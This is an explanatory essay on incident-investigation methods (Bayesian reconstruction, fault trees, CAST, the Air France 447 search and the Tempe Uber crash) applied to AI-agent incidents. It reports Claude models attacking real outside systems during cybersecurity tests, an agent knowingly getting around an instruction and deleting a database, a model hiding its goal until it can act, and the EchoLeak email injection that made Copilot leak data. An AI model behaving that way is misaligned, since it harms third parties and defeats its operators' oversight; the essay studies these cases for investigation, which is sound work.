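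Real cases need much larger networks. In *Casing the Joint* (2026), Van Leeuwen and Hampson modelled a Dutch supermarket robbery with 51 nodes, including 23 for the evidence and 15 for its reliability. They started with a 1 in 10,000 probability that the defendant was guilty, based on a rough count of gun-owning men in the area, and added the evidence in order.

The network accounted for overlap between pieces of evidence. The make of the defendant's car raised the probability of guilt from 73% to 87%. Two more pieces of evidence about the car, with likelihood ratios of 12 and 14 when considered alone, then raised it only to 89%. Multiplying those ratios as if they were independent would have raised it to more than 99%.

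Van Leeuwen and Hampson also found faults in their own model. Six nodes about the defendant's gun had no combined effect, which they had not intended. One witness's evidence had the highest ratio, 141, and raised the probability of guilt from 78% to 99.8%. She had at first recognised only the robber's accent, and identified him as her ex-partner only after learning who the defendant was. They thought her evidence deserved much less weight. They found these problems by calculating each item's ratio separately, following the probability as they added evidence, and trying every combination of 16 pieces of evidence.

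To find out which inputs matter most, an investigator can change them one at a time. Starting from the 95% result for the stop command:

| Input | Values tried | Probability that the command arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability that it arrived | 20% to 80% | 82% to 99% |
| Chance the engineer says yes if it did not arrive | 0.95 to 0.3 | 92% to 97% |
| Chance the vendor says no if it did arrive | 0.3 to 0.95 | 89% to 96% |
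| Chance the log records receipt if it did not arrive | 0.4 to 0.01 | 70% to 99% |

Changing two inputs together can affect the result more. If the agent could write to the log, the same range of priors gives probabilities from 37% to 90%, which leaves open whether the command arrived. If it could not, the range is 82% to 99%, so the command very probably arrived. An honest report would give both ranges, because 95% alone would hide the most important uncertainty, which is whether the agent could write to the log.

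### The search for Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The flight recorders could help explain why, but they were about 14,000 feet underwater. Searchers found no floating debris for almost six days. Ships then listened for the recorders' beacons but heard nothing, and sonar searches in 2009 and 2010 also failed.

In July 2010, the French accident investigators, the BEA, asked a team of analysts to work out where the wreck was most likely to be. Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, describe how they did it. The available information conflicted, so they organised it into three scenarios and gave each a weight after discussions with the BEA:

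- The wreck could be anywhere within 40 nautical miles of the plane's last known position (35%).
- It was probably close to that position, as in nine earlier accidents in which pilots had lost control at cruising height (35%).
- It was where the recovered bodies would have started drifting, according to estimates of winds and currents (30%). This scenario got less weight because the currents were so uncertain.

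The analysts combined these into a map of prior probabilities and treated each failed search as evidence. For every point on the map, they multiplied the probability by the chance that the searchers would have missed a wreck there, then rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1. For example, if a wreck is equally likely to be in either of two areas, and a search that would detect it 90% of the time finds nothing in one of them, the probability for that area falls from 50% to 9%.

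The analysts also had to decide how far to trust each search. The surface search had missed all the debris for six days. They thought this so unlikely for a working search that they gave a 70% chance that the search had been ineffective for some unknown reason. They gave each of the two beacons an 80% chance of having survived the crash, and the ships a 90% chance of hearing a working beacon within range. If the beacons' survival was independent, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the beacons would survive or fail together, the chance was 72%. The analysts leaned towards the second view and used 77%.

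They still had doubts about the beacons, so they made another map that assumed neither had worked. On that map, the wreck was much more likely to be near the last known position, although ships had already listened there. The next search began near the centre of the circle and found the wreck after one week, on 3 April 2011, in an area that the beacon search had covered thoroughly. The BEA later tested a recovered beacon, and it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery.

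The analysts' most valuable decision was to consider that the beacons might have broken, in which case the lack of a signal was not evidence of where the wreck was. Stone and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to calculate the probabilities of the wreck's position and the beacons' failure jointly, as a Bayesian network would.

They also say that planning the 2010 search without Bayesian methods delayed the discovery by up to a year. Welsh (2014), in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"*, is less sure, and suggests that the earlier searchers may have failed because they used different information and beliefs rather than a worse technique. Welsh credits the analysts more than their tool, and adds that a Bayesian analysis accounts only for the uncertainties people choose to include. This seems right. The case is still strong evidence that the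 method can combine conflicting sources well, because the result could be checked against the wreck's actual position, and most investigations never get such a check. The analysis addressed only where the plane was, and investigators needed the recorders to learn why it had crashed.

### Objections to the numbers

Nobody measured the figures in the stop-command example, and in a real case many of them would still be guesses. The English Court of Appeal made a similar objection in *R v T* (2010), a murder case that depended partly on a shoe print. According to *Forensic Science Evidence in Question* (Redmayne, Roberts and colleagues, 2011), the prosecution's expert gave the sole pattern a ratio of 5 because one in five shoes examined by the forensic laboratory had that pattern. The expert multiplied this by ratios for size, wear and damage to get about 100, but reported the result to the jury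 only as "moderate" support.

Under cross-examination, the expert also said that Nike had distributed about 786,000 pairs with that sole, while shops had sold about 300 million pairs of sports shoes. A rough calculation from those figures gives the pattern a likelihood ratio of several hundred instead of 5. The court called the data unreliable, allowed the appeal and said that footwear experts should not use likelihood ratios.

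The court was right to worry about a number that depends so much on the comparison group, but Redmayne and colleagues reply that the alternatives are worse. Saying that a shoe "could have made" a mark leaves open every other shoe that could have made it, and one expert's "moderate support" may be another's "very strong support". Explicit ratios also make mistakes easier to find. The Open University notes that damage visible in the prints did not match the defendant's trainers. The court noticed that the expert had given this mismatch a ratio of exactly 1, when it should have been below 1, in the defendant's favour.

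Norman Fenton, Martin Neil and Daniel Berger argue in *Bayes and the Law* that Bayesian methods have had little effect on legal practice because lawyers misunderstand them, experts rely too much on single likelihood ratios, and few people use modern software. They think Bayesian networks can answer most of the objections. Meester (2019) disagrees in *The Limits of Bayesian Thinking in Court*, arguing that analysing a full case this way isn't feasible and that assigning actual numbers raises serious problems. Networks do solve the problem of overlapping evidence, as the robbery case shows, but they don't supply the missing figures, and a larger network needs more of them.

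### Chosen priors and missing hypotheses

People can also disagree about the prior. *In Defence of Subjectivity* (Bozza, Taroni and Aitken, 2026) argues that a probability expresses what someone knows, so there is no true prior to discover. It suggests choosing a prior by comparison. For example, someone who finds a hypothesis as likely as drawing a red ball from an urn with 10 red balls and 90 white ones should give it 10%. Stating the prior as a number lets others challenge it.

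Bozza and colleagues add that strong evidence makes the choice of prior unimportant. In one American paternity case, only one unrelated man in 1,121 would have matched the child's genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calculates that the match makes the defendant's paternity at least 90% likely for any prior above about 0.8%. This argument works well for genetic evidence but much less well for testimony. In the stop-command case with a writable log, the evidence has a combined likelihood ratio of only 2.3, so people with very different priors will still disagree widely after considering it.

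Leaving out the prior can be much worse than choosing a doubtful one. In England, a jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons after a paediatrician testified that two natural deaths in such a family had a probability of 1 in 73 million. A court later overturned the conviction. The paediatrician's figure wrongly treated the deaths as independent, but even a correct figure would have needed to be compared with the probability of a mother killing two babies, which is also very low. Mackor and Prakken's *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events* uses illustrative figures of 1 in 850,000 for two natural deaths and 1 in 1.7 million for two murders. If those are the only possible explanations, the probability of murder is one third. If someone says that a well-behaved model would delete a database only once in a million sessions,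 an investigator should ask how often a misaligned model would be running there and delete one.

This calculation works only if the list of explanations is complete. Mackor and Prakken also discuss a Dutch couple who had 56 collisions in car parks in 74 months and faced charges of insurance fraud. An expert compared two hypotheses: that many of the collisions had a systematic cause, and that the couple were exceptionally bad drivers and every collision was accidental. The ratio favoured a systematic cause by more than a million to one. But the expert left out other possibilities, such as ordinary drivers with very bad luck, so nobody could turn that ratio into a probability of guilt. The expert also did not make clear that the first hypothesis already assumed 56 deliberate collisions, which very few people would cause.

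Bayes' rule cannot reveal a hypothesis that nobody has thought of. An investigator can reserve some probability for "something else", but then has to guess how well an unknown explanation would predict the evidence. Reporting only how the listed explanations compare is safer. In the stop-command case, the command either arrived or did not, but the investigator still has to define "arrived". A command that reached the agent's software but never entered the text the model was reading could count either way.

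### The reception in court

In *Regina v Adams* (1996), an English rape case, the defendant's DNA matched, but the victim had not picked him out and he did not fit her description. The Court of Appeal said that introducing Bayes' theorem "plunges the Jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity". Redmayne and colleagues point out that a later ruling in the same case concerned jurors using the theorem to weigh ordinary evidence, and did not forbid experts to use likelihood ratios for scientific evidence.

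Some judges have objected to giving a past event a probability, because it either happened or it didn't. The English Court of Appeal made this objection in a 2013 case about the cause of a fire, though it upheld the finding that a cigarette caused it. A contributor to a discussion on Understanding Uncertainty's *Court of Appeal bans Bayesian probability (and Sherlock Holmes)* remarks that this conclusion looks consistent with Bayes' theorem anyway. The usual reply to the objection is that the probability describes how much we know about the event, and we can be uncertain about the past. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) defend this kind of reasoning by judges, while admitting to "an element of vindicatorship" in their conclusions.

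*Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole* (Mackor, 2025) reviews Dutch rulings and finds that courts accept Bayesian analysis of single pieces of forensic evidence but have rejected experts' Bayesian analyses of whole cases. In 2015, an appeal court in The Hague set one aside because experts disagreed about which findings to include and how to estimate their probabilities. Mackor thinks the method itself is sound, but that an expert who chooses the hypotheses, the evidence and the numbers has in effect taken over the judge's job.

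Mackor suggests that judges could instead reach a provisional conclusion in the usual way and then check it with a rough Bayesian analysis. Spaić (2026), in *What Goes Around Comes Around*, replies that the objections to experts' analyses of whole cases also apply to judges' analyses. An incident investigator may be both the expert and the person who decides, so the worry about taking over the judge's job matters less, but the worry about who chooses the inputs still applies. A company under investigation should not be the only source of the probabilities that its own staff would lie or its logs would be wrong.

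### Use on AI incidents

Nobody appears to have published a Bayesian reconstruction of a real AI incident. The maintainer came close by estimating a 75% chance that nobody ordered the Matplotlib attack, but gave no priors or likelihood ratios, so a critic can't tell which step to dispute. Sidhu and colleagues describe incident analysis in AI safety as still at an early stage.

Some recent proposals would provide parts of such a reconstruction. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discusses Bayesian networks that estimate future risks and that modellers could update after incidents, but warns that large networks are hard to compute and to supply with probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists possible explanations for harmful behaviour, including poisoned training data, malicious instructions and the possibility that nobody attacked the system.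 That list would be a useful starting set of hypotheses. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes tracing the causes of an outcome only through certified records and counting suspect or missing records as explicit uncertainty. This would protect against mistakenly giving a writable log a ratio of 16.

Until someone tests the method on real incidents, investigators should probably use it only for narrow questions of fact, such as whether a command arrived. Incident collections may eventually provide better priors. Unlike courts, investigators of AI incidents can already measure some of the likelihoods. With a copy of the agent and its surroundings, an investigator could run it 200 times without sending a stop command and count how often the log records one anyway. False records in ten runs would support the figure of 0.05, and false records in eighty would support 0.4. Investigators can't measure the figures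 for the engineer and the vendor this way, but those figures affect the answer much less.

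## Root-cause analysis and systems-based accident analysis

An investigator may know that the agent deleted the retailer's database and that its password allowed the deletion, but someone still has to decide what to change. Root-cause analysis works backwards from the harm to conditions that an organisation can correct. The simplest versions follow a single line of questions and take minutes, while the most elaborate take months and cover everyone from the software engineers to the regulator.

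### The five whys and the fault tree

Toyota made the five whys famous. The investigator asks why the harm happened, asks why about the answer, and continues for about five rounds. At the retailer, the chain might run like this:

1. Why did the retailer lose its orders? The agent deleted the database.
2. Why did it do that? The engineer's instruction was no longer in its history.
3. Why not? The software dropped it when shortening the history.
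4. Why did the software drop an instruction? It kept only recent messages.
5. Why had nobody noticed? The software firm had never tested long sessions.

This would lead to a useful repair, but if someone had answered the second question with "its password allowed it to", the chain would have ended at the retailer's rules about access. Alan Card objects in *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017) that the method makes people follow a single causal path when an incident has many. In a dispute, whoever answers the second question largely decides who or what gets blamed.

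A cause-and-effect diagram, or fishbone diagram, can show several causal paths to the same harm. The investigator writes the harm at the end of a line and adds branches for kinds of cause, such as people, equipment and procedures. The diagram helps a team collect ideas, but it doesn't show which causes had to occur together.

A fault tree does. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s to study how a missile might launch by accident. To build one after an incident, an investigator follows these steps:

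1. Define the harm precisely. This is the top event.
2. List the conditions that would directly produce it. Join them with an AND gate if all of them are necessary, or an OR gate if any one is enough.
3. Do the same for each condition, stopping at basic events that records or tests can confirm.
4. Work out the minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that would produce the top event.
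5. Check the basic events against the evidence, and cross out every cut set that contains an event that did not happen.

Suppose the top event is "the orders were lost for good". That requires a deletion AND the lack of a backup. Either the agent OR the retailer's old clean-up script could have deleted the database, but the agent also needed a password that allowed it. The tree has two minimal cut sets:

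- the agent's command, the permissive password and no backup
- the script's command and no backup

If timestamps show that the script ran after the deletion, the investigator crosses out the second set. If both commands arrived at the same instant, both sets stay, so neither program is wrongly cleared, as each would be under the but-for test. The missing backup is in both sets, so a backup would have protected the orders whichever program deleted the database.

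### A fault tree for the Claude incidents

The incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests needed a live internet connection, a model willing to act and the lack of an effective block:

```
A Claude model harms an outside system
└─ AND
   ├─ The test has a live internet connection
   ├─ The model is willing to act
   │  └─ OR
   │     ├─ It treats a real target as simulated
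   │     └─ It accepts that the target is real but
   │        assumes the exercise permits an attack
   └─ Nothing blocks the action
      └─ AND
         ├─ The released models' safeguards are off
         └─ No live monitor is running
```

The two routes under "willing to act" describe Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The last gate is AND because either kind of protection alone would probably have been enough to stop the incidents. Anthropic found that the filters it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth, and that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour. Anthropic had run the tests without its usual safeguards, as is standard when measuring hacking skill.

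Anthropic's first, operational explanation and its later finding of misalignment are compatible. In the fault tree, the misconfigured connection (the operational cause) and the model's willingness to act (the misalignment) are inputs to the same AND gate, so each is a but-for cause of the incident.

Choosing one label can still do damage, because it affects what people fix. Suppose one test in 100 has a live internet connection by mistake, nothing blocks the model, and a connected model attacks 80% of the time. An attack then happens in 0.8% of tests. Halving the number of misconfigurations reduces this to 0.4%, and training the model to attack only 30% of the time reduces it to 0.3%. But the UK AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access when it tested Mythos 5. In a test like that, the training would still reduce the attack rate from 80% to 30%, but preventing misconfigurations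 would have no effect. A company that had labelled the earlier incidents "operational" would have worked on preventing misconfigurations, which would not have helped in that test.

The branches affect each other, so the calculation needs care. Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, which made it easier for them to mistake real systems for simulated ones. The misconfiguration therefore opened the connection and also made a model more likely to misuse it. An investigator could get the wrong answer by multiplying the chance of a misconfiguration by the 80% from tests in which models knew they were online.

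The tree also leaves out matters of degree, such as how quickly a model disregards a reminder of its limits. It stops at "the model is willing to act" because Anthropic found no single root cause in training.

### Layers, levels and control

Fault trees work best for equipment, where a part either fails or doesn't. Other methods try to explain why an organisation allowed the conditions for an accident to build up. *Translating Systems Thinking into Practice* traces this approach back to the early 1900s.

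The psychologist James Reason compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese. Each defence has holes, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Some holes are active failures, such as an operator's mistake, which have an immediate effect. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing, which managers or designers may have created years earlier. The comparison encourages investigators to look beyond the last person who could have prevented the harm, but it doesn't explain why the holes lined up.

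Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, proposed in 1997 that investigators map an accident across levels of society. His diagram, called an AcciMap, puts government at the top, followed by regulators, company management, technical managers, the people doing the work, and the equipment and surroundings. Arrows show how decisions at one level affected the others. Rasmussen argued that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes an organisation towards the edge of safe operation, even though each decision seems reasonable to the person making it.

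Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, went further with STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A controller, which may be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on something, gets feedback about it, and relies on a model of its current state. Accidents happen when the controls fail to keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. For example, a program may brake gently because its designers expect a person to brake hard, while the person expects the program to do it.

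Leveson's procedure for applying STAMP to an accident is CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). It has five parts:

1. **Gather the basic information.** Define the system under study, the loss, and the hazard, meaning the dangerous state that led to the loss. State the limits that should have prevented that state. Describe the events without judging anyone, and list the questions they raise.
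2. **Draw the control structure.** Show who or what was supposed to control the hazard, what instructions each controller could give, and what feedback it got.
3. **Examine each controller.** Start with those closest to the harm. Record each one's responsibilities, what it did or failed to do, what it knew, and why its decision made sense to it at the time.
4. **Examine the structure as a whole.** Look for problems that involve several controllers, such as poor communication, commercial pressure, a weak safety culture or changes over time.
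5. **Recommend changes, and check them.** Give someone responsibility for each change, and find out later whether it worked.

Analysts using CAST don't look for a root cause. Leveson thinks the idea of a root cause appeals to people because it makes an accident look easy to fix.

### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's experimental software was driving the car, a Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

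The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the official report of the US National Transportation Safety Board, reconstructs the last seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | What the car's data show |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with lasers, detects an unknown, stationary object |
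| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary and then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's path and plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle fully in the car's path. Steering round her is no longer possible, and it suppresses braking for one second |
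| 0.2 | An alert sounds as the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez takes the steering wheel |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit Herzberg, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking across the road.

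Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. After the delay, the software braked hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether; otherwise it slowed the car gently and sounded an alert. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. However, an independent laboratory's track test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy or slowed significantly.

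### What was the operator looking at?

Vasquez told NTSB investigators that she had been monitoring the tablet showing the driving software's status. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, she said that neither her personal phone nor her work phone was in use until she called for help.

The records contradict parts of this. The tablet showed nothing that needed a response, and she had not touched it for about 19 minutes. Hulu reported that her personal phone was streaming the talent show *The Voice* from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. A camera inside the car showed her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

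In June 2018, Bloomberg News' *Uber's 'safety driver' was watching 'The Voice' before self-driving crash* (2018) reported that the police had refuted the safety driver's statement. The records do refute the claim that neither phone was in use, but a streaming record shows only that a programme was playing, not that anyone was watching it. In 2023, her lawyers said that the show was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on her work phone, which was on her right knee (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*).

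The camera footage doesn't show which phone she was looking at. It shows her taking a phone from a backpack before the trip and placing it in the bottom of the console, out of view. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her, a reasonable inference from the streaming record. The lawyers' account is weaker because it came five years later and contradicts what she first told the investigators. Even so, the messaging company's record of when she opened messages would have been better evidence than anyone's recollection.

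All accounts agree that the operator was looking down instead of at the road, and the NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to begin reacting in time to prevent the crash. That holds whether she was watching television or reading work messages, but the difference matters a good deal in explaining why she was looking down. Watching television would have meant breaking a rule for her own entertainment, whereas if she was reading work messages, an investigator would also have to ask whether Uber expected operators to read them while the car was moving.

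### One cause for the court, several for the NTSB

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone had distracted her. It listed as contributing factors Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

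Visual Expert, a website about human perception in accidents, argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's analysis. The argument has some merit, since the report says that humans are very poor at monitoring automation and calls Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of complacency, yet puts her failure first and Uber's decisions second. The report is not strictly inconsistent, because a predictable failure can still be a cause. But nothing in the evidence required putting her failure first. That order reflects the NTSB's practice of naming a probable cause and listing other factors under it.

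The criminal case narrowed the list further. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they would not charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. The prosecutor said that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", while her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car alone.

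A court has to decide whether this defendant broke the law, so its silence about Uber's management is not a finding that management had no causal role, though readers can easily mistake it for one. Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) reports that a worried insider at Uber phoned the lead detective to say that Vasquez would take too much of the blame and that Uber had ignored risks in its hurry to get cars on the road. The call seems to have had little effect. Laid-off employees in Arizona received a separation package with a non-disclosure agreement, so others with similar knowledge had a reason to stay quiet.

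### Following one witness or asking all of them

Each party to the Tempe crash could have given a plausible, mostly true chain of answers to repeated "why" questions. Soon after the crash, Uber's representatives told the investigators that avoiding Herzberg was the operator's job. Their chain runs from the collision to the missing brake command, to the operator's phone, to a broken rule, and ends with a dismissal. The defence's chain runs from the operator's distraction to her working alone, and ends with the managers who removed her colleague. An engineer's chain might end with the software that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions.

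CAST would make an investigator examine all these parties and record where the evidence about each one is weak. The NTSB did not use CAST, but its report and Wired's interviews provide much of the material:

| Party | What it knew | Why its decision made sense to it | What remains disputed or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez | She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving | The car rarely needed her, and her supervisor had never reviewed her footage | What she was looking at |
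| Uber's engineers | The software raised false alarms | They expected an attentive operator to brake in a real emergency | What evidence they had that a lone operator would stay attentive |
| Supervisors | Uber had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in 11 months | They trusted the operators and did not want them to feel spied on | How often they checked footage, since Uber recorded only violations |
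| Managers | A new tablet had made note-taking simpler | One operator per car let Uber test more cars | Whether cost was a reason, which some staff believed and Uber denies |
| Arizona officials | Uber was testing on public roads | They wanted to attract the industry | How much they knew about Uber's safety practices |
| Herzberg | According to her daughter, the two of them often crossed there to charge their phones at a socket in the median | A brick path in the median looked like a walkway | Whether she saw the car or expected it to stop |

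The table shows that each group relied on a protection that another group was weakening, which none of the single chains would have shown. The engineers limited the car's braking because an operator would be watching. The managers then removed the second operator, who might have noticed that the first was looking at a phone. The supervisors rarely watched the recordings that would have shown how often operators did this. Every decision had a reason, but Uber had no safety department or dedicated safety manager to consider the decisions together.

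The 18 phone violations show how an organisation can misread feedback. Uber treated each violation as one person's lapse, retraining nine of the operators and dismissing the other nine. A CAST investigator would ask whether so many lapses meant the job was too hard to do alone. Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division, had apparently reached a similar conclusion. Wired reports that he emailed executives and lawyers five days before the crash, urging them to put a second operator back in each car.

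CAST has its own weakness with testimony, because asking "Why did this make sense to you at the time?" invites hindsight and self-justification, especially from someone who may face a lawsuit. When Vasquez answered the NTSB's questions, Uber was paying her lawyer, and its own attorney was in the room. Miller's email is better evidence of what executives had heard than any later account from them, because he did not write it to explain a death. An investigator using CAST should fill in the second and third columns from documents of the period where possible, and mark the entries that rest on later interviews.

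After the crash, Uber kept Volvo's emergency braking on, removed the one-second delay, restored the second operator and installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds. It also created a safety department. According to Uber, its later software began braking more than four seconds before impact in a simulation. A finding that an employee broke a rule would not have led to any of these changes.

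### Causes inside an AI agent

Investigators could ask Vasquez what she knew. When the decision-maker is an AI agent, they can instead use the three groups of causes that Ezell and colleagues propose: system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. The system factors include the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" only to classify behaviour, without assuming that an agent has a human-like mind.

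They illustrate the groups with EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data. The scaffolding's poor filtering is a system factor and the malicious text is a contextual one, but the cognitive error is less clear. The model may not have recognised the instructions as untrustworthy, or it may have recognised this and followed them anyway. Outsiders can't tell which without the model's reasoning and the rest of the logs.

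The framework is harder to apply to a model that pursues a goal nobody wanted. Suppose the retailer's agent has learned to finish tasks by any means, and knowingly gets around the engineer's instruction without making a technical mistake. It seems odd to call this an error, since the agent did what its training had led it to do.

The framework can classify this case. Its definition of cognitive error includes performing an unintended or undesirable task, its list of decision-making errors includes choosing or ranking goals incorrectly, and its system factors include training that reinforces the wrong goal. An investigator could therefore record the training as a system factor and the choice of goal as a cognitive error, which is better than having "malfunction" as the only category.

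However, the same entry would cover an agent that once misjudged which of two instructions took priority. Clearer instructions should help that agent, while the other may need retraining. Ezell and colleagues also define cognitive errors as observable flaws in an agent's outputs or behaviour, so an investigator would have little to classify if a model hid its goal and behaved well until it had an opportunity to act on it.

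Mythos 5 treated a real system as simulated, and in Anthropic's re-runs, better information did not clearly change what it did unless the proof was unmistakable. Its persistence therefore belongs under decision-making as well as understanding. Classifying it only as an error of understanding can lead investigators to the wrong remedy, which is to supply better information. Before settling on a category, an investigator can correct the supposed error in a re-run. If the agent then behaves well, the category was probably right. If it carries on, the investigator should look at what its training rewarded.

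CAST needs a similar adjustment. An investigator can establish what text the model had received, what feedback its actions produced and which behaviour its developer had rewarded, but can't rely on the model's own account of why a decision made sense. The developer's training staff then count as controllers too, and the investigator can ask them what they believed the rewards would teach the model.

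### Criticisms and replies

Hospitals have used root-cause analysis widely, and much of the criticism of it comes from healthcare. In *The problem with root cause analysis* (2017), Mohammad Farhad Peerally and colleagues argue that the name encourages people to look for a single cause. They also object that investigations stop at arbitrary points and often recommend weak remedies, and that the organisation under investigation can influence the findings.

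There is good evidence that root-cause analyses often lead to weak remedies. Kathryn Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 root-cause analyses from one American medical centre and found that the most common recommendation was training, followed by changes to processes and reminders of existing policy. Several kinds of incident kept happening despite repeated analyses. Reason (1997) suggests that people choose responses such as "write another procedure" and "blame and train" because they relieve anxiety, even when they don't make the next accident less likely. The equivalent in AI would be to add a line to an agent's standing instructions after every incident. The problem extends well beyond hospitals. The Energy Institute, the energy industry's professional body, notes in its guide *Reporting, investigating and learning from incidents, accidents and events* (2026) that international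 regulators still want more rigorous analyses that uncover underlying causes.

Defenders reply that these are mostly faults of practice. American patient-safety experts relaunched the method in 2015 as RCA², for "root cause analyses and actions". RCA² ranks remedies by strength, with physical safeguards above training courses, and each team is expected to recommend at least one of the stronger kinds. Every investigation has to stop somewhere, and an arbitrary stopping point does less harm if the investigator states and explains it. Organisational pressure is harder to fix with a better method. In its report on the Tempe crash, the NTSB could criticise Uber's safety culture partly because it was independent of the company.

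Two investigators may also reach different findings from the same facts. In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), Jonas Lundberg and colleagues examined eight investigation manuals and argued that a manual's underlying theory of accidents shapes which causes its users find. Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock (2010) had air traffic controllers classify the factors in incidents using a military version of HFACS, a widely used scheme based on Reason's work. The controllers agreed with one another too rarely for the results to be reliable. Ezell and colleagues cite HFACS as a model for investigating AI agents, so someone should test whether different people using their own categories would classify the same incident the same way.

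The Tempe crash was an unplanned test of the same kind. The day after it, the city's police chief said the collision would have been difficult to avoid in any driving mode. Her department later called it "entirely avoidable" and calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 42 feet short of Herzberg. The NTSB largely agreed with the police about what an attentive operator could have done, but also blamed weaknesses at Uber and in Arizona. Visual Expert rejected the emphasis on the operator altogether. The police changed their position because they had better evidence. The other disagreements are mostly about which causes to emphasize, and more data from the car would not have resolved them.

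This suggests that investigators are more consistent about events than about the importance of causes. The more elaborate methods don't obviously solve the problem. Peter Underwood and Patrick Waterson (2014) analysed a British train derailment with STAMP, AcciMap and a method developed from Reason's layers, and found that all three could take account of the wider system. STAMP followed systems theory most closely, but the other two presented findings more concisely. CAST also takes a lot of time and needs access to people at every level, and it can produce a long list of flaws without showing which matter most.

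An investigator can combine the methods to cover some of these gaps. In the retailer's case, the investigator would use a fault tree to show which conditions had to occur together, then use CAST to examine why the people responsible for each condition had allowed it. If the parties disagree about the result, a second team could analyse the same records without seeing the first team's findings, and the two teams could publish their differences.

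## What incident databases can and cannot show

Public collections of AI incidents can help the retailer's investigator find out whether other companies' agents have deleted databases. They are less helpful for finding out why, because most of their entries come from news stories, and the people who write the entries have rarely seen a log.

### The main collections

A nonprofit runs the AI Incident Database with human editors. Its numbering had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, compared with just over 750 incidents in 2024.

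The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor gathers its material automatically from news articles, and listed about 19,565 incidents and hazards in early December. That total is not a count of harms, because hazards are events that could lead to harm but haven't yet. The monitor's coverage is also broad. One of its latest entries is a Dutch data company's lawsuit over OpenAI's use of the company's product database for training. AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is another repository that draws on public reports.

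MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* takes all its incidents from the AI Incident Database. It uses a language model to sort them by type of risk, cause and severity, and displays a confidence rating for each classification.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller. It lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, which METR collected for its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026. METR found 18 of them in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies shared the other two anonymously. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task. Claude Opus 4.7 does part of the scoring, although seven of the cases are about Opus 4.7.

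### From announcement to database entry

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems, and news outlets published reports the same day. Anyone can submit such a report to the AI Incident Database by entering its web address, author, date and full text in a form. An editor then checks whether the database already covers the event, and either adds the report to the existing entry or writes a new one.

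*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a new entry to have a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a credible near harm, and adequate evidence. The system must also pass a loose version of the but-for test, which establishes that it was involved but not why it behaved as it did.

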